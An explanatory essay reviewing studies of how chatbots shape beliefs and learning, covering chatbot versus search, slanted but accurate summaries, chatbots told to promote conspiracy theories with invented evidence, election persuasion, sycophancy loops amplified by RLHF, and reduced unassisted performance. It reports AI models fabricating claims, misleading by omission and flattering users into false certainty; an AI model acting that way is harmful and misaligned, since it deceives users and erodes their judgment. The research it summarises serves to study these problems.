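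The answer key also has some odd entries. It marks as true the claim that renewables provide 50% of UK energy, when they provide about half of the country's electricity and a much smaller share of its energy. It marks as false the claim that some scientists have said lockdowns had little effect on death rates, though some have said this. A participant who checked these claims carefully could have lost points for answering correctly. Such mistakes affect both groups, but they add noise, which makes two tools look more alike than they are.

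The trial covered four issues in one country, and its sessions were short. The models it tested are now old, and none of them searched the web. Current models get more facts right, so a repeat might well favor chatbots. It would also be harder to run, because many search pages now open with an AI-written summary.

### Other comparisons with search

Smaller experiments have found similar results. In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey asked people in two nationally representative US samples about crime rates and vaccine safety. They gave participants ChatGPT, Google or no help with the questions. ChatGPT users learned more than people with no help and about as much as Google users.

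Yu and Karatoprak Ersen (2026), in *Search or Chat?*, used a newer model, GPT-5 mini. Their 194 participants listed arguments for and against a familiar proposal, such as banning bottled water, before and after researching it. Chatbot users added 2.8 new arguments on average and search users 2.6, a difference well within chance. About two-thirds of each group left their opinion exactly where it was. Here the chatbot users took longer, at 8 minutes compared with 5.5, so the time saved in the UK trials isn't guaranteed. A sample of this size can detect only moderate differences, and most of the participants lived in South Africa, so the result is weak support on its own. (A later section covers deeper learning.)

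However, Jaidka and Furniturewala report in *Chatbot-guided Search delivers Low-Relevance News and can exacerbate Gender Gaps* that chatbots gave less relevant news and can widen the gap in political knowledge between men and women.

Learning as much from an AI as from a web search also depends on the AI's answers being right. In Møller, Pierri and colleagues' *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), 917 people answered questions about short videos, some with help from an AI assistant that had processed the videos. The assistant helped a lot at first. When the researchers made it give wrong answers in the last round, accuracy fell to about 20% among people who hadn't watched the relevant part themselves, but their confidence stayed as high as before.

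Matching web search is a modest achievement, because search results are slanted too. *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* (2026) reports bias in both kinds of system. It describes an audit before the 2024 European Parliament elections, in which bots in five countries put neutral queries to Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo, and similar ones to Copilot and ChatGPT. In the UK trials, researching the topics moved people's political views in a progressive direction, whichever tool they used. This may be because the facts on these topics pointed that way or because the sources leaned that way, and the trials can't distinguish between these explanations.

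### How an accurate answer can tilt opinion

An answer can leave a lopsided impression even if every sentence is true, because it includes only some of the relevant facts. Suppose there are 20 relevant facts about a strike, ten favoring the strikers and ten favoring the employers. A summary has room for five, and four of those favor the strikers. If each fact multiplies the odds that the strikers are right by 1.5 in the direction it favors, the five together multiply them by 1.5³, or about 3.4. A reader who began at 50% and took the five facts for a fair sample would end at about 77%, while a reader who saw all 20 would stay at 50%.

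The way a summary frames the facts it includes can affect what readers believe, even if a fact-checker going line by line would find nothing to correct. For example, "workers walked out over pay" and "workers shut down the city" can describe the same event. The order of the facts also matters, as does whether the summary gives a reason for one side's actions but not the other's.

In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) had 1,912 US participants read short accounts of two events: the Seattle General Strike of 1919, in which 65,000 workers stopped work for several days, and student protests in 1968 that led to the creation of ethnic studies departments. Some participants read Wikipedia's account, and others read one by GPT-4o, written either with ordinary instructions or with a liberal or conservative slant.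 All the AI accounts were factually accurate. Participants then gave their views on related questions, such as when strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

| Account | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – | – |
| GPT-4o, ordinary instructions | 3.57 | +0.10 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal slant | 3.67 | +0.21 | 0.28 |
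| GPT-4o, conservative slant | 3.36 | −0.11 | −0.13 |

(The differences come from unrounded averages.)

A d of 0.14 is small. If one reader in ten moved a full point, from "moderate" to "somewhat liberal", and the other nine didn't move, the average would rise by 0.10. At that effect size, a randomly chosen reader of the ordinary GPT-4o account would hold a more liberal view than a randomly chosen Wikipedia reader about 54% of the time.

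The result for the ordinary account is also less certain than the others. When Shu and colleagues analyzed liberal, moderate and conservative readers separately, the ordinary account had no significant effect in any group, and a further analysis moderately favored no effect in each. An overall effect is unlikely to be absent from every group, so this one is either very small or partly due to chance. The liberal slant moved all three groups by about 0.2, while the conservative slant had a clear effect only on conservatives.

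The comparison with Wikipedia shows that the two accounts have different effects, but not which is closer to balanced. However, Shu and colleagues found that GPT-4o tended to frame many similar events in a liberal way, even with a simpler prompt.

Daniel Karell, one of the researchers, told PsyPost that he had half expected to find no effect. He thinks the experiment worked because few people know these events, and that accounts of the September 11 attacks would probably have changed nobody's mind (Dolan, 2026, *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*). That may explain why the chatbots in the UK trials changed political views no more than search did, since most British adults already have opinions about immigration. Karell also suggests that small effects could build up over many uses. But readers who encounter other slants elsewhere might equally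 return to their earlier views, and nobody has followed readers for long enough to find out which happens.

### Chatbots with instructions to mislead

GPT-4o's ordinary accounts were slanted even though no one had requested a slant. A company or government could also instruct a chatbot to take a side, and the effects are then much larger.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated the chance that it was true between 25 and 75 out of 100. A chatbot then argued for or against the theory, usually for five to ten minutes, and the participant rated it again. In three of the experiments, the researchers allowed the chatbot to invent evidence. An AI fact-checker judged about nine in ten of the theories false,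 and AI ratings of this kind agree well with those of professional fact-checkers.

| Chatbot | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against | False claims when it argued for the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 27% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 23% |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 41% |
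| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 89% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82% |

On average, then, the chatbot was not clearly more persuasive when it argued against a conspiracy theory than when it argued for one. One participant in the second experiment thought it 49% likely that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behavior, and 99% likely after GPT-4o argued for it with made-up evidence. However, very large changes were more common when the chatbot argued against a theory. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when it argued against their theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it.

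Models that made more false claims were not clearly more persuasive. Claude's share of false claims was about half of Gemini's, and it raised belief by at least as much. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* quotes David Rand, who worked on these experiments, as saying that "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth". Claims probably persuade people if they sound like facts and there are many of them.

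OpenAI's GPT-5.2 is missing from the table because it complied in only 21% of the conversations in which it was instructed to promote a theory. It usually argued against the theory instead, so belief fell by 14 points. All of these models have successors, which may behave differently.

Instructing GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut its effect by about 7 points. Costello and colleagues attribute this largely to the roughly 15% of conversations in which GPT-4o refused to argue for the theory or argued against it. Their own figures suggest a more even split. When GPT-4o did argue for the theory, it kept 64% of the standard effect, or roughly 7.6 points, so weaker arguments account for about 4 of the 7 points lost, and the refusals and reversals for about 3.

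The selection problem remained. Even with almost no false claims, GPT-4o could still pick suggestive facts and leave out the context that made them innocent, which Costello and colleagues call "paltering". AIhub quotes Rand making the same point about the election experiments described below, that "even arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission".

### Corrections, and what people would repeat

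After the conversations in which the AI promoted a theory, participants learned that it had probably misled them, and a new chatbot rebutted the earlier false claims one by one. In the first experiment, this lowered belief in the theory by 19 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. The person whose belief had risen from 49% to 99% ended at 10%.

So the harm was reversible, at least within the hour. But the correction was close to ideal, because it came immediately and included an admission of deceit, and the new chatbot could read the whole earlier conversation. Someone misled by a chatbot at home gets none of that. A rebuttal of false claims would also have less to rebut if the misleading argument contained only true ones.

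In the last experiment, participants also wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation. When the chatbot argued against the theory, the share who would publicly post in its favor fell by 24 percentage points. When Claude or Grok argued for the theory, that share rose by only about 9 points, which could be chance, even though private belief had risen by more than 20. People seem to be more careful about what they say in public than about what they tentatively believe. That could reduce how many posts supporting the theory other people see, but nobody in the experiment actually posted anything.

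Participants who trusted AI more moved further in both directions, while frequent users of AI moved less. Politics, religion and age made no reliable difference.

### Election experiments

Lin and colleagues published the best-known experiments on AI persuasion about political candidates in *Nature* in December 2025. Before the 2024 election, about 2,300 Americans rated Donald Trump and Kamala Harris, then talked for roughly six minutes with a chatbot that supported one of them. According to Nature Asia's press release on the study, *Artificial intelligence* (2025), participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them.

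Smithsonian magazine's *Can Chatting With an A.I. Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs?* reports that a pro-Harris chatbot moved Trump supporters almost 4 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and a pro-Trump chatbot moved Harris supporters a little over 2 points towards Trump. It also reports shifts of about 10 points in similar experiments in Canada and Poland, and 10 to 14 points on legalizing psychedelic drugs. The shifts likely varied with how settled people's views were, since few Americans had much left to learn about Trump by the autumn of 2024.

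Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, compare the US result, a move of 3 points on a rating scale, with a realistic estimate for political advertising, which is less than one percentage point of vote choice. The comparison somewhat overstates the chatbots' relative effect, because a 3-point move on a rating scale isn't the same as 3% of voters changing sides. About a third of the chatbots' effect remained a month later. The chatbots had instructions to stick to facts, but in all three countries those that supported right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims.

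*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that ChatGPT was less persuasive in arguing against common misconceptions when people thought it was politically biased. ChatGPT was defending the consensus view of economists, so suspicion of bias made people less likely to accept better information.

### Conversation or page?

Unlike a search summary, a chatbot can reply to the user, but it is unclear whether this makes it more persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found that conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive to UK adults than a 200-word message by the same model. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found no clear advantage for interaction over a generic message.

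In *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) matched the content more closely. Just before the 2024 election, they gave 5,432 registered US voters either an AI-written warning about false rumors of election fraud or unrelated material. The warnings lowered belief in the rumors, even after the election, and worked about as well in an article as in a chat. Only a tenth of participants got an article, so the experiment would have missed a small difference. Still, my best guess is that conversation persuades mainly because it delivers more material, which a long enough page can also do.

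### Looking something up and being argued with

The exception is another UK trial by Luettgau and colleagues, in which 1,711 people researched the same kind of topics with GPT-4o. For some of them, the model was instructed to persuade, or to flatter and agree. Neither instruction made a detectable difference to how well people told true statements from false ones (estimate 0.03, interval −0.06 to 0.12). The next section covers flattery over repeated exchanges.

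Hackenburg and colleagues, some of them at the same institute, found large effects on political opinions in the same country. In their experiments, 76,977 people talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, and their opinions moved an average of 9.4 points towards the model's side. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would have moved opinions by an estimated 15.9 points. GPT-4o moved them by 8.6 or 11.8 points, depending on the version.

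| | Trial with persuasive instructions | Persuasion experiments |
|---|---|---|
| What the person was doing | Researching a topic | Discussing an issue with a chatbot that argued one side |
| What the researchers measured | Belief in true and false statements | Agreement with the chatbot's side |
| Comparison group | People using ordinary GPT-4o | People who had no persuasive conversation |
| Result | No detectable difference | 9.4 points |

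People in the main UK trial spent about nine minutes per topic, and the persuasive conversations also lasted nine minutes on average, so a difference in time spent doesn't explain the gap.

The outcome measure explains much more. The persuasive instructions told GPT-4o to argue for a randomly chosen side and to use only accurate information. Someone who hears only true facts about crime may come to favor longer prison sentences without believing anything false, and a test of factual beliefs won't detect that change.

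A simple average of political opinions could also miss a chatbot's influence. Suppose GPT-4o argues for tougher sentences with 100 people and for lighter ones with another 100, and moves each person 10 points towards the side it argued for. The average opinion of the 200 people would not change. To detect the effect, researchers have to measure how far each person moved towards the side their chatbot took, as Hackenburg and colleagues did.

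If ordinary GPT-4o answers already shift opinions, a comparison between two versions of GPT-4o also won't measure that shift.

The accuracy rule probably weakened the persuasion, but it can't explain a null result by itself. Lin and colleagues also told their chatbots to stay factual, and GPT-4o lowered belief in conspiracy theories by 11 points even when instructed to be accurate.

There may also be a real difference between hearing a chatbot argue a case and using one to look something up. Hackenburg and colleagues found that chatbots persuaded more when they made more checkable claims, and each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more opinion change. Instructions to supply facts and evidence raised the effect from 8.3 points to 10.6, and made the most persuasive models less accurate. A chatbot arguing a case chooses the subject and keeps making claims, whereas someone looking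 up what a prison place costs can get a figure and stop.

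## What happens when a user's views shape the answers they receive?

In the persuasion experiments, researchers decided which side the chatbot would argue, but in ordinary use the user often determines this, usually without meaning to. A man who asks "My new tablet is giving me this cough, isn't it?" has shown which answer he expects, and chatbots tend to give it. The tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy is called sycophancy.

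*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) cites a test of seven families of models in which remarks such as "I believe the answer is X" led the models to agree with a wrong answer 64% of the time on average. In another test it cites, models dropped a correct answer for a wrong one in about 15% of cases after the user objected. Those models are now old, but newer ones still do this to some extent.

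### The loop, step by step

A user reveals a view by stating it or by how they word a question, and the system's answer leans towards that view. The user takes the answer as independent evidence and becomes more confident, so their next question reveals a stronger view. The man with the cough might go from "Could it be the tablet?" to "How long will the cough last once I stop the tablet?", which does little to prompt the chatbot to mention acid reflux.

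Suppose he starts 60% sure that the tablet is to blame and asks three times. He believes that each reply is 80% reliable and independent of the others, but the system always says yes. At 80% reliability, a yes is four times as likely if he is right as if he is wrong, so by Bayes' rule each yes multiplies his odds by four.

| | Odds that the tablet is to blame | Belief |
|---|---|---|
| Before asking | 3 to 2 | 60% |
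| After the first yes | 6 to 1 | 86% |
| After the second | 24 to 1 | 96% |
| After the third | 96 to 1 | 99% |

Suppose a user is 60% sure of something and becomes 99% sure after an AI system agrees with him three times. If the system would have agreed whatever the truth was, its answers gave him no evidence, and he should still be 60% sure. If 100 well-calibrated people did the same with their own 60% hunches, about 40 of them would end up 99% sure of something false.

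He has overrated the system's reliability, and he has also counted one source three times. Even an honest system that was right 80% of the time would mostly give the same answer for the same reasons if he asked again, so three yes answers from it should leave him not much more than 86% confident.

Search engines can produce a milder version of this loop. Batista and Griffiths cite research showing that people search for "caffeine health risks" rather than "caffeine health effects" without noticing that their query is one-sided. But a search engine can only return existing pages, while a language model can write new text to fit the user's view.

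### Evidence drawn from the user's own guess

Batista and Griffiths treat sycophancy as a problem of sampling. Suppose a user is considering several hypotheses and tells the chatbot one of them, h\*. An unbiased chatbot would reply with an example taken from the world, and enough such examples would lead the user to the hypothesis that fits the world best. A sycophantic chatbot replies with the kind of example one would expect if h\* were true. The user doesn't know this and applies Bayes' rule as usual. Batista and Griffiths average the resulting belief over the hypotheses the user might have stated and the examples the chatbot might then have given. If p(h) is the user's belief in a hypothesis h beforehand and p(h | d) is the belief after seeing an example d, the result is

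average of p(h | d) = p(h),

so the average belief after the exchange is the same as before it.

Individual users' beliefs can change, however, even when the average stays the same. Suppose 100 people each think that explanation A is 60% likely and B 40% likely, and that 60 of them mention A to the chatbot and 40 mention B. If each person keeps asking about the explanation they first mentioned, the 60 become nearly certain of A and the 40 nearly certain of B. The average belief in A is still 60%, but everyone has become nearly certain without learning which explanation is true. This only requires people to assume that the chatbot's examples are a fair sample. They don't need to be biased or want to be right.

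To test this, Batista and Griffiths recruited 557 people for a version of the 2-4-6 task, which the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. Participants saw 2-4-6 and tried to guess the rule. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but 2-4-6 also suggests narrower rules, such as "increases by 2". Participants stated a rule and rated how likely it was to be correct, from 0 to 100. GPT-5.1 then showed them another sequence, and they guessed and rated again, for three rounds in all. Every sequence was supposed to fit the true rule, but the AI's instructions differed between groups.

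| Sequences the AI showed | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Chosen to break the participant's guess (such as 2-8-14 for "increases by 2") | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Chosen to fit the guess (such as 8-10-12) | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| GPT-5.1's own choice | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The clearest difference is between the first and last rows. People who saw random sequences found the rule five times as often as those who got GPT-5.1's ordinary behavior. Most of them still didn't find it, but they lost confidence in their wrong guesses. However, 16% of the people who saw random sequences gave no final rating, compared with 2% of those who saw fitting sequences, which may have distorted the averages somewhat. The other differences in discovery are less certain. Compared with sequences that broke the guess, GPT-5.1's ordinary behavior led to significantly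 fewer discoveries only on a one-sided test, and sequences that fitted the guess did not lead to significantly fewer.

The choice of examples misled people, even though all the examples were true. GPT-5.1 may not have chosen them to please anyone. Batista and Griffiths list as one possible cause that a person who states a rule in a guessing game can seem to be asking for an example of it. Praise was probably not the main problem, since 11.8% found the rule in a fifth group whose AI was instructed to be enthusiastic and make them feel intelligent.

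### Can a perfect reasoner spiral?

By late 2025, the Human Line Project had documented almost 300 cases in which long conversations with chatbots left people highly confident in outlandish beliefs, such as having made a fundamental mathematical discovery. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, asked whether this could happen to someone who reasons flawlessly. (A later section covers how common distorted beliefs are in real conversations.)

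They simulated a user who is unsure whether vaccines are safe. In the simulation they are safe, and she starts at 50%. Each round has four steps:

1. She states an opinion, picked at random according to her belief. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are safe, she says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot looks up two facts, each with a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth.
3. With probability π, the chatbot is sycophantic and makes whichever claim best supports the opinion she just stated, even if it has to invent one. Otherwise it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it honestly.
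4. She updates her belief by Bayes' rule, assuming that the chatbot is always honest.

Each claim changes her odds by a factor of 1.5, so she becomes 99% sure that vaccines are dangerous once she has heard 12 more claims against them than for them. Chandra and colleagues call reaching that level of certainty a catastrophic spiral. They ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value of π they tried.

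With an honest chatbot, the user almost never spiraled. The rate of spiraling was significantly higher when one reply in ten was sycophantic, and it reached 50% when every reply was. In that case, her final belief depended only on which opinion she happened to voice early on. A chatbot that made random false claims did less harm because its errors didn't depend on her opinions.

Making the chatbot truthful helped but did not solve the problem. When a user says that vaccines are dangerous, an honest chatbot gives her a fact against them 40% of the time. A sycophantic chatbot that gives only true facts can do so whenever at least one of its two facts is against vaccines, which happens 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). Most of the facts she hears then support her mistaken view, even though all of them are true.

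Chandra and colleagues also simulated a user who has been warned. She knows exactly how the chatbot chooses its replies but has to estimate how often it flatters her as they talk. The warning made spirals much rarer but didn't eliminate them. With a chatbot that could invent claims, spirals were more common than with an honest chatbot when 10% to 50% of replies were sycophantic. Above that range the rate fell, because constant agreement is easy to notice. A sycophantic chatbot that stated only facts misled her more often than one that could invent claims, probably because selective facts are harder to detect. When she did detect heavy flattery, she discounted the replies and her belief stayed near 50%, so she avoided a spiral but learned little.

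A reasoner who starts at even odds and has an accurate picture of what the chatbot might do still faces a small risk. She will wrongly reach 99% certainty in at most about one in 99 conversations, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she considers possible. Chandra and colleagues reply, fairly, that even a tiny increase matters when a billion people use chatbots. A more serious problem is that no real warning describes a chatbot's exact strategy, and general notices about AI mistakes do little. Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe that he was "trapped in a false universe", eventually suspected his chatbot of sycophancy but kept spiraling.

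A person who ignores the chatbot can't spiral at all, so Chandra and colleagues aren't quite right when they also argue that humans can resist no better than an ideal reasoner. Real people can be more gullible than the simulated user, but they can also be more stubborn, as many people who judged photographs of faces were.

### Advice about quarrels

Unlike a question about vaccine safety, a question about who is at fault in a personal dispute often can't be settled by looking up the answer, and the chatbot gets only one side of the story. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged all the posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51% of the time. In a case that The Decoder quotes, someone had hung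 their trash on a tree in a park with no trash cans. The top human reply explained that visitors are meant to take their trash home, while GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

The 51% figure is weak evidence of flattery, because choosing at random would also have favored the posters half the time. A comparison with human advisers on general requests for advice is more convincing. The humans endorsed what the person had done or planned in 39% of the replies that took a clear position, and the models did so much more often.

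Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own past with GPT-4o for eight turns. Cheng and colleagues instructed one version to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and another to treat them as the opposite.

| Difference between the agreeable and the critical version (seven-point scales) | Imagined conflicts (two experiments) | Own conflict |
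|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.04 and +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to apologize, make amends or change | −1.45 and −1.03 | −0.49 |

Of the people who got agreeable replies, 50% apologized or admitted fault in their messages to the other person, compared with 75% of those who got critical replies. People also trusted the agreeable version more, and in the live chats they rated their likelihood of returning to it 13% higher. A warm tone did not significantly change how much the replies swayed people, and neither did believing that a human had written the advice.

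No group talked to a balanced chatbot, so the experiments can't separate the effect of agreement from the effect of criticism. The agreeable version may have made people more stubborn, or the critical one may have made them more apologetic. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this gap and say that people often took "neutral" replies as approval. Participants' preference for the agreeable version is also less surprising given that the alternative condemned them. Nobody knew who had been at fault in the participants' own conflicts, so some participants may have had nothing to apologize for.

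### A small bias that comes back larger

A feedback loop can also involve many people, when a system learns from their judgments and passes them on to others. Glickman and Sharot (2024) built a small loop of this kind in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. They showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second each and asked whether the faces looked more sad or more happy on average. Half of the sets were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. An image classifier trained on their 5,000 answers labeled sets "more sad" 65% of the time.

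A new group of 50 people then judged such sets of faces, saw the classifier's answer and could change their own. Over 300 trials, the share of "more sad" among their initial answers rose from 50%, before they had seen any of the classifier's answers, to 61% in the final block. They gave these initial answers before seeing the classifier's answer for the same faces, so they had picked up its bias rather than copied it.

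The classifier exaggerated the bias because the human answers were noisy. If the faces gave no clue and 53% of the answers in the training data were "more sad", the best way to predict those answers would be to say "more sad" every time. The classifier did this when Glickman and Sharot trained it on random answers with a 3-point lean toward "more sad". When they trained it on nearly perfect answers with the same lean, its bias was 3 points.

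When people took the classifier's place in the chain, the bias did not grow, partly because people deferred less to each other. They changed their answer in 11% of disagreements with a person, compared with 33% with the classifier. When Glickman and Sharot told participants that the classifier's answers came from a person, the share of "more sad" answers reached only 55%.

This was an image classifier, not a chatbot, and the loop ran only once because nobody retrained the classifier on the second group's answers. The same kind of learning can also improve people's judgments. In a task with moving dots, the average error in people's own judgments fell from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points when they worked with an accurate algorithm. A biased algorithm influenced people just as strongly as the accurate one, but they thought it had influenced them less.

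### Why user ratings can reward agreement

Chatbots also learn from many people's judgments, including judgments about which of two replies is better. Developers train a "reward model" to predict those choices, then adjust the chatbot so that it produces replies with higher predicted rewards. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyze an idealized version in which

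new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward),

where β measures how hard the training pushes towards high rewards.

Suppose a user's question contains a mistake, and the model can only agree with the user or correct them. Before training, it agrees 30% of the time. If raters prefer the agreeing reply with probability p, training multiplies the odds of agreement by (p / (1 − p))^β.

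| Raters' preference | β | Agreement after training |
|---|---|---|
| 55% prefer agreement | 5 | 54% |
| 55% prefer agreement | 10 | 76% |
| 55% prefer correction | 5 | 14% |

A slight preference among raters can thus become a strong tendency in the model, much as the classifier amplified a slight skew in its training data. The same training makes a model less sycophantic if raters prefer corrections (last row).

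Shapira and colleagues tested publicly available reward models on questions in which the user suggests or insists on a wrong answer. For 30% to 40% of these questions, replies that agreed with the user scored higher on average than replies that corrected them. Picking the highest-scoring of many replies made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the rest. So human feedback produces flattery on a large minority of questions like these.

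Raters may prefer answers that agree with a user's mistaken view because agreement seems kinder, or because they share the mistake. If the second reason is important, ratings from the person who asked the question, such as a chatbot user's thumbs-up, should be the worst kind to train on, as Shapira and colleagues conjecture. Anthropic has also found that when conversations with its chatbot, Claude, could undermine users' judgment, the users tend to view those conversations favorably.

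In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts and urged them towards impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward, which, together with other changes, weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI called this an early assessment, so the explanation is likely but not established. Users in a small trial before the launch liked the new model. Some expert testers said that it felt "slightly off", but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead. It began withdrawing the update three days after completing the rollout.

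### What laboratories have done since

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems with a model's behavior as grounds for blocking a launch. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it also promised to give more weight to long-term user satisfaction. That may help, but users can be satisfied over the long term and still hold false beliefs.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a false belief. The penalty is just large enough to stop training from increasing such agreement, so it preserves the other benefits of training as much as possible. To use it, a developer needs to know which beliefs are false and to detect agreement reliably, including agreement by omission, which is not easy when the subject is a quarrel between friends.

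The available measurements show a decrease in sycophancy. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, a page on a benchmark-results site, lists sycophancy scores of 14.5 for GPT-4o, 5.2 for the standard GPT-5 model and 4 for the GPT-5 version that reasons before answering. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence* reports that in early tests with real users, the prevalence of sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones. However, a leaderboard is a weak source, and OpenAI has since replaced all of these models.

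Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers 37,657 conversations from a sample taken in March and April 2026. An automatic classifier checked whether Claude pushed back, held its position when challenged and gave praise only when it was deserved. According to a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, the classifier found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations. The rate was higher in conversations about relationships (25%) and spirituality (38%), where a chatbot has few facts it can use to contradict a user.

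Anthropic used new training data to halve the rate of sycophancy in relationship guidance between Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. This comparison comes from a stress test in which the models continued real conversations where earlier versions had been sycophantic, so it doesn't give the rate in everyday use. Anthropic has released newer models since. The two companies' figures come from different tests, so they can't be used to judge whose models flatter less.

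### When the loop doesn't take hold

Some users who notice a chatbot's flattery discount it, while others accept it. In several studies cited by Chandra and colleagues, people detected sycophancy in a chatbot's answers. One participant compared the chatbot to a "yes man" whom nobody takes seriously, but others thought its agreement was justified or even welcome.

Agreement may also affect people less than it does in the three-yes example. People in the photograph experiment tended not to change their belief when the AI agreed with them, which would stop the loop at the first reply. Agreement backed by facts and sources, as in Wu and colleagues' experiment, is more likely to keep the loop going.

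Dohnány and colleagues describe the severe cases as "bidirectional belief amplification", in which a chatbot's tendencies and a vulnerable user's own biases reinforce each other. Cheng and colleagues think almost anyone is susceptible. Both could be right, since becoming a point more self-righteous about a quarrel is much less severe than losing touch with reality.

The best evidence against a general effect is the UK trial, where instructing GPT-4o to flatter or persuade made no detectable difference to how well people told true statements from false ones. One possible reason is that the researchers chose the statements participants looked into. Someone who asks what a prison place costs hasn't revealed a view, so the model has nothing to agree with.

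Another possible reason is that the effects cancelled out. If flattery moves people towards the side they already favor, those who start out right become more accurate and the others less so. Batista and Griffiths' argument implies this pattern, in which individuals grow more certain but the average belief doesn't change. They also cite experiments in which short conversations with sycophantic AI made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. To find such an effect on factual beliefs, researchers would have to analyze people who started out right separately from those who started out wrong.

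If the loop depends on the user revealing a view, a neutral question should weaken it. The man with the cough could ask, "What might cause a dry cough in someone who started a blood-pressure tablet three weeks ago?" This gives the chatbot the relevant fact without revealing what he suspects.

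## What do people learn when the answer is supplied?

A well-worded question may get the man with the cough a good answer, but it won't teach him to work out the side effects of his next prescription. He probably doesn't need to learn that. But a student who asks a chatbot to solve (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6 was given the problem to practice subtracting and multiplying fractions, not because anyone needs the answer, 5/16. Copying the answer gives the student no practice.

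To find out what someone has learned, researchers measure unassisted performance, which is how well the person does a task after the AI help is removed. Unassisted performance can fall while performance with the AI rises.

### Why effort helps

To solve the fraction problem alone, a student has to remember that 1/2 equals 4/8, subtract that from 7/8 and then multiply. Recalling something, which psychologists call "retrieval", makes it easier to remember later. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) cites a review that ranked practice tests among the most effective ways to learn, well ahead of studying the material for the same amount of time.

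Reading a worked solution requires much less recall than solving the problem alone. Each step looks obvious once written down, so a student can follow all of them and still not know how to start the next problem. Working alone also shows students what they can't yet do, but it doesn't feel productive. Strömberg and colleagues also cite evidence that students who have to work harder in class take the extra effort as a sign that they are learning less.

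But not all effort helps people learn. Someone who spends twenty minutes stuck on a misunderstood word learns very little, and a short explanation would let them get on with the problem. An AI can give that explanation or do the whole problem, so it could help or harm learning.

### Losing the AI after ten minutes

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people in the US. In the first, participants worked on 15 fraction problems. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12, then lost it without warning and did the last three alone. The researchers had already given GPT-5 each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. A control group worked alone throughout. Participants could skip any problem, and those who got one wrong saw the correct solution.

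| Last three problems | Solved after AI help | Solved by control group | Skipped after AI help | Skipped by control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The way the researchers excluded people inflated the 17-point gap in the first experiment. They dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the AI could pass that test by copying its answers. Together with an attention check, this removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 with AI. The control group therefore lost many more of its weakest members than the AI group did. If the excluded people would have solved a quarter of the last three problems, including them would have made the averages about 61% for the control group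 and 56% for the AI group.

Liu and colleagues fixed this in the second experiment by giving everyone a short test before the AI appeared and excluding people based on their results. The two groups then lost similar shares of people, and the gap shrank to 6 points, a small effect (d = 0.20) that chance alone would seldom produce. The difference in skipping was no longer significant, so this experiment is only weak evidence that people gave up more easily.

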